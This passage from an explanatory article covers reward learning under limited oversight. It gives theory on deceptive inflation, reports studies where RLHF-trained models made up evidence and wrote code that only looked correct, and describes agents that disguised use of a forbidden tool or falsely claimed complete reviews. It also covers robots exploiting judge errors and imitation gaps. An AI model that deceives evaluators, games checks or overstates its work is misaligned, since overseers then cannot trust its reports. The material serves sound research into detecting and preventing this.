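3. π does not have the highest possible J.
4. The truly best policy π* does not have the highest possible J_obs.

The proof is short. For any attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the believed return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The right-hand side is the evaluation error, which is larger for π because π scores better than π* but is worth less. The left-hand side must be larger too, which rearranges to

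[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0.

At least one bracket is positive. If it is the first, π shows deceptive inflation, and if it is the second, π shows overjustification.

The fourth condition rules out ties. Suppose NumPy never fails to install, and the person is certain that a silent log means success. Then stopping and installing quietly have the same believed return. An assistant that stops fools the person completely but meets neither definition, because its J_obs is no higher and there was no underestimation to remove.

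The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Changing the training algorithm does not help if the comparisons still come from the same logs.

### The same feedback can fit different goals

Part of the problem is that the reward model assumes the person saw everything. *Belief-aware* training instead takes the person's beliefs as given and looks for rewards on the true states that would explain their choices between logs.

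This works in the NumPy example, even though the log doesn't distinguish stopping from a quiet success. A return is a sum of rewards for the states along the way, so we can calculate the missing value from other logs. The value of installing Python and stopping equals the value of installing Python and then openly failing at NumPy, minus the value of openly failing without Python, plus the value of doing nothing. The trusting person scores a silent log 4.5 above that. They think there is a 90% chance that NumPy is there, so NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

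The method can fail in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the person thinks the two settings are equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both kinds are actually worth 10, but the person would make the same choices if success were worth 0 with errors left visible and 20 with errors hidden. An assistant trained on the wrong values would hide errors, and more comparisons would not correct it.

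The general result uses a matrix **B** of the person's beliefs, with one row for each log and one column for each attempt. The choices depend on the returns G only through the product **B**G. If returns G′ satisfy **B**G′ = 0 and can arise from rewards on states, then G + G′ fits the choices as well as G does. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*, and they prove that feedback determines the returns, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. In one of their examples, some of the goals that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ignoring the person's limited view does.

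They tested both methods on these small problems with a simulated person, whose exact choice probabilities and beliefs they knew. All four settings used r = 1.

| Setting | Best policy | Standard method learned | Belief-aware method learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | try openly | hide errors | hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | stop | try openly | stop |
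| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | install quietly | stop | install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | install quietly | install verbosely | install quietly |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four settings and the standard method in none. Each method learned the same policy in all ten training runs. The feedback was ambiguous in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it does not show that anyone could measure a real person's beliefs well enough to use the method. A further theorem partly eases this concern by showing that, without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred returns.

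### Would a person catch on?

The person in this model does not adjust their beliefs to the policy they are judging. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. For example, someone who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its errors would treat every silent log as a failure. In the 50% example, hiding errors would then score 3, less than the 3.5 for the honest attempt.

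A person cannot learn this from the logs alone, so someone sometimes has to inspect the computer. Suppose an inspection always reveals a hidden failure, and the person still has a suspicion of 0.5 about the silent logs that nobody inspects. With r = 1, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once someone inspects more than two-thirds of the silent cases. With r = 4, inspecting one in nine is enough. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for a good balance between full inspections, which take more resources, and partial ones, which take fewer.

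They also assume that people's choices follow believed returns in a regular way, which they call optimistic. Less regular choices would not generally help. In one of their examples, the best option usually gives the same observation as a worse option but occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. Training never picks the best option, whatever people choose. If people prefer the shared observation, training picks the worse option, which always produces it. If they prefer the third outcome, training aims for that instead.

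The example also makes the simplifying assumption that the log depends only on what happened to the computer. Real assistants also write reports on their own work, so they can influence the person's beliefs more directly. The person could ask the assistant what it did, but would then need a way to get an honest answer, as with the SmartVault.

### Beliefs about features

A theoretical follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), assumes that people think in *features*, such as "CUDA works" or "the assistant hid a failure", since nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of computer states. Each feature has a value to the person, and the return of an attempt is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The person's score uses the same values, but weights them by how strongly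 the person *believes* each feature to be present.

Suppose a person with suspicion 0.5 scores four CUDA logs, and the true costs are as before with r = 1.

| Log | Features the person believes in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | half a hidden failure | −3 |
| Drivers only | drivers, half a hidden failure | −2 |
| Drivers, then an error | drivers, open failure | −4 |
| Drivers, then CUDA | drivers, CUDA | 11 |

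The first row gives a value of −6 for a hidden failure. The second then gives 1 for the drivers, and the others give −5 for an open failure and 10 for CUDA. All four values are correct, so the dangerous ambiguity is gone. The list of features removes it by treating a successful installation as the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the person did care about that difference, the list would be wrong and the feedback would not reveal it.

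Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity. Since nobody has a list of a real person's features, they also look for a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows. A model that is both complete and covering can stand in for the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of what the AI represents. They leave testing this to future work.

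### When each side lacks information

Lang and colleagues' assistant knows everything about the computer, and its training drives it towards whatever looks good. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that harm can also happen when the assistant wants the same thing as the person. In this game, only the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe, and only the person knows how much they value each outcome. The AI can act at once or ask first. If it asks, the person can trust it or step in.

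In one version, a coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login system, and the chief executive, who is not a programmer, oversees it. The agent has read the code and found a bug that the rewrite would expose. For this executive, the rewrite is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

That is above zero, so she would approve the rewrite if the agent asked. Asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so the agent goes ahead and the logins fail. She would step in only if she thought the chance of harm was above 430/1270, or about 34%.

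The outcome changes if both sides understand that the agent asks only when it has found a problem. She then knows from being asked that the rewrite is unsafe, and she stops it. The agent does not know how much she minds login failures, and assumes a 50% chance that she would want to stop an unsafe rewrite. When there is a bug, asking gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would want to stop an unsafe rewrite is above 100/840, or about 12%, however unlikely she thought a bug was beforehand.

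She can also learn from experience over repeated rounds. In Tong's main version, which has a warehouse robot and the same payoffs, every possible result of one unsafe action raises the supervisor's estimate above 34%, but by then the harm has happened once. Most of these results, such as a stack of goods toppling into the aisle, never happen when the action is safe.

Tong's solution depends on the AI and the person sharing a goal. An assistant trained on believed return would ask a question only when doing so improved its score, so its questions would not reliably signal danger.

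### Language models trained on limited checks

Experiments with language models have found the gap that the theory predicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions and write programs, and people with limited time judged the output. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, perceived performance rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. The models learned to make up evidence, to argue consistently from bad logic, and to write unreadable code that passed superficial checks.

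A control experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved. People's approval rose slightly or fell, and their rate of accepting wrong work rose much less than under the imperfect reward.

Unlike the person with the log, these people could read the whole answer or program, but they lacked the time or skill to check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about invented references. Someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and the usual way of collecting human preferences skips this laborious step.

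Training can also favour actions that the score ignores. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, three small language models answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before training, they used it in less than 1% of cases. After reinforcement learning on task success alone, they used it in at least 99.7%. They presented the result as an ordinary web search in 5% to 15% of cases, up from 0.1% or less. The experimenters planted the tool, so these figures do not show how often such shortcuts occur elsewhere. Most of the use was undisguised, as one would expect when concealment does not raise the score.

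Models already in use also give people a false picture of their work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) looks at coding agents that were given each task five times. On 19 of 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted five solutions, all of them wrong. Someone who counted only submissions would have recorded all of these attempts as completed.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how much they had covered. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and an agent got credit for a file if it saw a single distinctive line. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of attempts. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report either claimed full coverage or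 did not mention the gap, with rates ranging from 59% to 96% across models.

The study does not test whether training on limited checks caused this. It does show that agents falsely claiming a complete review overlooked planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, a difference that the reader of a report can miss.

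## A drawer-opening robot scored by a vision model

The simulated hand fooled people because their camera did not show enough, but a judge can also be wrong even when the camera shows everything the judge needs. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a vision model scoring its attempts from camera images. The vision model gave almost the same score for opening the upper drawer as for opening the middle one, and training made the robot open both drawers more often.

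### The policy and its judge

Most of the experiment took place in a physics simulator. The cabinet has three drawers, and the upper one starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further out than it started. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves little. The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so the researchers could sort the attempts without using images.

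The robot uses a *diffusion policy*. Diffusion models, which also power many image generators, learn to remove noise. This policy starts with random numbers in place of a short sequence of movements, then removes noise in several steps, using images from the robot's two cameras, until a plausible sequence remains. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes new images and repeats the process. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

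In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text). Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects. It estimates a task's progress and whether the task has succeeded, and can also compare two videos. Luo and colleagues gave it eight frames from a third camera and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward.

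Each training run used 5,040 attempts. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with a reward calculated from the true position of the middle drawer. They also tried a second judge, RoboReward-8B (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *RoboReward*, 2026), which grades an attempt from 1 to 5. They tested every policy in the same 512 simulated situations.

### More of both drawers

The table gives the average changes from the starting policy, in percentage points.

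| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| True position of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer increased both outcomes. The runs with the true reward used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, so the extra wrong-object failures must come from Robometer's scores. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern.

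These figures leave out attempts that opened both drawers, because those count as successes. If we count every attempt that pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the increase is 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true reward.

Robometer's developers recommend using it differently, by rewarding progress throughout the attempt and ending the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. This did not help, because wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points while successes rose by 5.7. In a separate set of drawer attempts, applying the 0.6 threshold would have counted 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, compared with 73% of real successes.

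Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 robot arm with a real cabinet of the same dimensions. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy on the physical robot | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the true position | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

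The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 of 40 trials each, compared with 3, 5 and 4 for the three policies trained on the true position. The 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the Robometer policies clearly made this error more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

### Why both usual checks pass

Before trusting a reward model, an engineer would normally check that it can tell successes from failures, then watch whether the success rate rises during training. Here the success rate did rise. The accuracy check also passes, because of the kinds of failure it averages over.

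A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against these 72, barely better than guessing, and 0.914 for successes against the other 352. The overall figure is the weighted average:

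(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Wrong-object failures make up only 17% of the weight in the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that figure would still have been 0.76.

Something similar happened with a second starting policy, which had already had some training on vision-model rewards. Across about 21,000 attempts by this policy and its trained versions, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, but it scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (an AUROC of 0.372).

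The success rate rose because training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little. The robot was learning to pull drawers open, but not which drawer to pull. Luo and colleagues compared what the second policy did in each test situation before and after training. Over five runs, 302 of the attempts that had achieved little turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes.

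### The answer was in the picture

Robometer's mistake could have come from a poor camera angle. To find out what it was responding to, the researchers kept the images of 3,584 attempts fixed and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction | Average score if the middle drawer opened | Average score for a wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
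| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores drop sharply when the instruction is about a cup, so it uses the instruction to identify the kind of task. But it scores opening the middle drawer higher when the instruction names the top drawer than when it names the middle one. It fails to connect the word "middle" or "top" with the right part of the image. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 if the middle drawer had opened and 4.83 if the top one had.

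A person watching the videos can tell which drawer opened, so a better judge could distinguish the two outcomes from the same eight frames.

Robometer's training may explain the weakness. To include wrong instructions, its developers took two videos of different tasks, picked one of the two instructions, and trained the model to report zero progress for the video that did not match. But if one video shows a robot folding a towel and the other shows a robot opening a drawer, the kind of task is enough to tell them apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. That may not be enough, because RoboReward's training data already included successful videos paired with instructions that the robot had not carried out or had only nearly carried out.

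### Why a lower-scoring failure can still spread

The starting policy's wrong-object failures scored slightly lower on average than its successes, at 0.61 against 0.64. Even so, training does not favour the successes and drop the failures. The rule from the opening section, which multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(score/β), explains why.

The rule follows from what this kind of training tries to maximise. Let outcome *i* have score rᵢ, starting probability qᵢ and new probability pᵢ. Ideal training maximises

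the sum of pᵢrᵢ − β × the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first sum is the average score. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving.

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome *j* to outcome *i* cannot improve the total. This move changes the average score by ε(rᵢ − rⱼ) and the penalty by εβ[ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)], so the two changes must be equal. This holds for every pair of outcomes, which means that rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the same number for all of them. Solving for pᵢ gives

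pᵢ = qᵢ e^(rᵢ/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, this is approximately

pᵢ ≈ qᵢ [1 + (rᵢ − r̄)/β],

where r̄ is the starting policy's average score. An outcome then becomes more common exactly when it scores above the *average*.

In the drawer task, the other failures average about 0.18 and make up 68.7% of attempts. They pull the overall average down to

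0.172 × 0.64 + 0.141 × 0.61 + 0.687 × 0.18 = 0.32.

Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above that. The next table shows the full rule at three strengths of training, giving each attempt its group's average score.

| Outcome | Average score | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 60.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% | 23.0% | 36.9% |
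| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58.4% | 47.3% | 2.4% |

The trained policies ended with 27.4% successes, 25.0% wrong-object failures and 47.6% other failures, fairly close to the column for β = 0.5. In this simplified calculation, wrong-object failures become more common until the policy's average score passes 0.61. By then, they make up about 37% of attempts, and few other failures remain for them to replace.

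Luo and colleagues made a more careful calculation using the score of each attempt, choosing β to match the rise in Robometer's average score. The calculation predicted increases of 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. The measured increases, over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation got the direction right but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, probably because it can only change how often the policy does things it already did, while real training also produces new behaviour.

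If wrong-object failures score highest of all, strong training makes them replace successes too. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed starting points for the noise removal. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice this from the falling success rate.

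### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can be tried before training. Luo and colleagues did this with a new task in which a robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby.

The policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, so it picked a cube mainly by position. In one scene, 74% of the cubes it stacked came from the first of the two positions, and 78% did when the cubes swapped places. The instruction names a colour, but whether the policy stacks the right cube depends on where that cube is.

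Robometer's scores for the starting policy's stacks also depended on position.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube (correct) | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In either position, Robometer scores the correct cube slightly higher than the decoy. But the policy never chooses between two cubes in the same position. When the red cube is in the first position, a correct stack scores 0.55 and a decoy stack scores 0.67, so training should favour the decoy. When the cubes swap places, the red cube scores 0.73 and the decoy scores 0.52, so training should favour the red cube.

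The researchers made these two predictions before training, and both were right. With the red cube in the first position, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, training on Robometer reduced decoy stacks from 18% to 0%.

A third test put the red cube back in the first position but used a blue decoy in half of the attempts. Robometer scores stacks of the blue cube at only 0.12 to 0.17, so it can distinguish colours when they differ enough. The policy has the same position preference for both decoy colours, and the first position scores higher when averaged over both. The prediction was that decoy stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to 0%, even when the decoy was near-red. Applying the rule to the near-red attempts alone would have given the wrong prediction.

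### A check before training

These results suggest a check that anyone can run on a reward model before using it:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

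In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, it replaces a correct stack, so it is compared with successes. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, which people can label by watching the videos if there is no simulator to label them.

Luo and colleagues trained the full policy in nine studies, and the check was right in all of them. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in four, and they made seven of these predictions before training. The check also works on real images. In videos of the physical robot before reinforcement learning, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

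Choosing the right comparison takes some knowledge of the policy. When the red cube was in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34, but training eliminated them, so the drawer task's comparison would have raised a false alarm. Someone also has to know which mistake to label, and the starting policy has to make that mistake often enough to give a reliable average. The check misses any trick that the policy discovers only during training. So far, the evidence comes from two tasks and one kind of mistake.

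### Putting the other drawers back

If the check predicts trouble, gentler training does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures grow steadily as the policy moves away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" makes things worse, because Robometer gives the middle drawer an even higher score when the instruction names the top one.

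Luo and colleagues fix this by changing the images that Robometer sees. After each attempt, they use the simulator's record to redraw the same eight moments with every object that the instruction does not name back where it started. The robot and the named object stay as they were. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position. The average score for wrong-object failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes changes little, from 0.64 to 0.61.

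Training on these re-rendered rewards raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, which was about as good as training on the true position. The resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, decoy stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

In one control experiment, drawing the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement does not come from the second drawing. In another, the researchers gave a score of zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

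The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states, which rules out training directly on a physical robot. It also assumes that the robot should be judged only by what happens to the objects in the instruction. If the robot has to move a box out of the way to reach a drawer, the new images would show the box back in its original place, which could make a good attempt look impossible. The repair removes a misleading part of the overseer's view, but it also hides any damage to other objects. If the robot knocks over a cup, the new images would show the cup still standing.

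A different fix, which uses labels, avoids this problem. The researchers trained a small classifier on images from the policy's own cameras, taken during 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. When they used its output as the reward for the second starting policy, successes rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the classifier works only for this task, whereas a model like Robometer can judge many tasks without new labels.

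### How other robot judges compare

Robometer is one of the better judges of its kind. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from Robometer's, tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. One test used failures that looked like successes, in which the robot made the right movements without the required effect or used the wrong object or destination. A judge gave *false credit* if it scored such a failure at least as highly as a typical completed attempt at the same task.

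| Judge | False credit |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

There were only 34 failures in this test, so Robometer's 9% is three attempts. A low rate across many tasks is also weak evidence of a low rate on any particular one. The drawers differ only in position, and if Robometer cannot tell them apart, it will repeat the same mistake thousands of times while a policy trains on that task.

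The judges had more trouble following an attempt as it happened. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, even the specialised robot judges lowered their scores at most half the time. Unlike a dropped object, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction.

The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same robot video with several instructions that meant the same thing. When the rewording replaced an action with a description of the goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a successful grade to 30% of the videos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%, and the two RoboReward models for 9% and 11%. Newer versions of the general-purpose models have since been released, but the comparison suggests that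 training on robot videos helps more than size does.

That training may not carry over to new settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that only decides whether an attempt succeeded. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2% on a familiar type of robot. In laboratories and setups that were new to it, it scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen started from. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the familiar robot with only four images per attempt.

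Some videos don't show enough to judge. A person labelling 200 videos from public collections for Chen's test found 65 too ambiguous to call. None of the judges that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested had a way to report that a video lacked the answer, and many reported progress even when the camera showed nothing of the task.

Vision-model rewards can still improve robots despite these errors. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to train a physical robot on a simple task, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With a smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached only 55%, partly because that model often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object. Robometer avoided that mistake on this task but made a similar one with the drawers, so a reward model that works well on one task may not work well on the next.

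Lee and colleagues also found that reward models with smaller errors produced more successful policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. On a physical robot, RoboReward-8B led to more successes than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, but fewer than rewards from people did. These comparisons measured success rates, which also rose in the drawer experiment, so they could have missed an increase in wrong-object failures.

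A judge can be good enough for sorting finished attempts but not for reinforcement learning. When Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked finished attempts by Robometer's final score and kept the top tenth, every attempt they kept was fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection. Reinforcement learning, unlike sorting existing videos, changes what the robot does next, and it gives the policy thousands of chances to find an outcome that the judge scores too highly.

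## A student that copies a better-informed teacher

An overseer that knows more than the policy can also cause problems. In imitation learning, a teacher may choose its actions using information that the student will never have. The student learns to copy those actions without the information behind them, and can end up performing worse than it would have without a teacher.

### Why engineers give teachers extra information

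Suppose engineers want a simulated robot to walk using only camera images. If they train it by reward from the start, it has to learn to interpret images and move its legs at the same time, by trial and error. But the simulator holds the exact position and speed of everything in it. Engineers can train a teacher by reward on those numbers, which is much easier, and then train a student to predict the teacher's actions from images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) describes this as separating "learning to see" from "learning to act".

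Copying a better-informed teacher often works. Song and colleagues trained simulated figures, including a humanoid and a dog, to move using images. The best students with a teacher learned faster and performed better than policies trained on images by reward alone. Driving policies and language models also learn from better-informed teachers.

### Four doors and a long corridor

Weihs and colleagues show how copying a better-informed teacher can fail with an example called Poisoned Doors. A student faces four doors. The first has a lock with a ten-digit code, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2, and opening the door is always worth 1. The code never changes, so the student can learn it. The other three doors have no lock. One of them, picked at random for each attempt, is worth 2, and the other two are worth −2.

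The teacher knows which unlocked door is worth 2 and opens it. The student doesn't know, so to the student an unlocked door is worth (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 on average, and its best policy is to enter the code and earn 1. But the teacher never enters the code. It opens each unlocked door a third of the time, and every attempt looks the same to the student, so a perfect copy picks one of the three at random and earns −2/3 on average. With 100 doors, it would earn −1.96.

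Training the student by reward after it has learned to imitate does not easily fix the problem, because the student has to unlearn its habit and then find the right code by chance among 59,049 possibilities. In Weihs and colleagues' experiment, pure imitation earned −0.59 and the usual combinations of imitation and reward earned −0.17. Training by reward alone earned 0, the reward for entering a wrong code.

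In their second example, the "lighthouse", the student starts in the middle of a line of cells numbered from −10 to 10. The goal is at one end, and we suppose the student can see only one cell to each side. The teacher knows where the goal is and reaches it in 10 steps. A sensible student walks to cell 9, where it can see cell 10. Half the time the goal is at cell 10, and the student reaches it in 10 steps. Otherwise it turns around and needs 28 steps in total, so the average is 19.

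The copy does much worse. The teacher never has to search, so its actions contain no examples of searching. Until the copy has seen one end, the teacher's advice is "left" in half of the states that fit what the copy has seen and "right" in the other half, so the copy moves left or right at random. It takes 9² = 81 steps on average to get 9 cells from the start this way. It then knows where the goal is and needs another 10 steps on average, for a total of 91. On a line ten times as long, the sensible student needs 199 steps on average and the copy needs 9,901.

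### The best copy is an average

Both failures follow from a short result that Weihs and colleagues call *policy averaging*. Write T(a | s) for the probability that the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*, and π(a | o) for the probability that the student takes it when its view is o = f(s). Imitation usually minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average over training states of

−Σₐ T(a | s) ln π(a | o).

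This is small when the student gives a high probability to whatever the teacher does. If the student can learn any policy that depends only on its view, the minimum is at

π(a | o) = T̄(a | o),

where T̄(a | o) is the teacher's average probability of taking action *a* over all the states with view *o*, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

To prove it, take all the training states that share one view *o*. The student must use the same probabilities in all of them, so the factor ln π(a | o) is the same throughout, and the average loss over the group is −Σₐ T̄(a | o) ln π(a | o). Now subtract the loss that the student would have if it played T̄ itself. The difference is

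Σₐ T̄(a | o) ln [T̄(a | o) / π(a | o)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between T̄ and π, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So the student's best choice for this view is T̄. The student can choose its probabilities for each view separately, so the same holds for every view.

The *imitation gap* is the difference between the teacher's policy and this best copy. In Poisoned Doors, the random copy has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, when choosing a door. The best policy available to the student is to always choose the locked door, but that policy would have an infinite loss because it would give zero probability to everything the teacher does.

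If the actions are numbers and training minimises the squared error, the student outputs the average of the teacher's actions. If a drone's teacher passes a hidden pillar on the left as often as on the right, the drone may learn to fly straight at it.

Copying can also fail when there is nothing to search for. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, describe a prize that is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. The teacher always opens the correct door, so a student that copies it opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average. Always opening the left door would earn 1, but the teacher's actions show only which door is correct, not how much the prize is worth.

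### Why more teaching does not close the gap

More examples only give the student a more accurate estimate of the average. A larger network doesn't help either, because the proof already covers every policy the student could base on its view.

A third idea, used in the widely used method *DAgger*, is to let the student act, have the teacher label each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, and train the student on those labels. This solves a different problem, where a small error can take the student into situations that never came up in the teacher's own runs. It also changes how often each state occurs, and so the weights in the average. But the teacher still gives conflicting labels for states that look alike to the student.

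Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured this in a game called Corners. The player starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher knows which one, but the student has 60 steps and could visit all four corners in at most 28. Students that copied recorded runs succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as if they had gone to one random corner and stayed there. DAgger raised this to 38%. Students trained by reward alone succeeded every time.

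In a control experiment, the researchers gave the students the teacher's information, and every copying method matched or came close to the teacher in this game and three other tasks. This is good evidence that the missing information had caused the failures.

### When the student can work out the missing fact

The gap disappears if the student can eventually infer the fact from what it observes. A legged robot cannot directly measure how slippery the ground is, but its legs move differently on ice than on grass. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) therefore gave its student a history of readings from the robot's own body, on the hypothesis that the student could recover at least part of what its teacher knew about the terrain.

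*RMA* (2021) makes the inference a separate step. In the simulator, one network compresses facts such as friction, motor strength and terrain height into a short list of numbers, which the walking policy uses. A second network learns to estimate that list from the robot's recent movements and actions. It only has to work out how the robot should adjust, not the exact friction. A two-legged version (*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, 2022) uses the last 70 time steps, or about two seconds.

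A student that has a history must also learn how to use it. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole attempt. After each pull, the player gets a usually accurate signal of whether the lever was correct. The teacher knows the correct lever and pulls it most of the time. A student could find the correct lever by trying levers and watching the signals.

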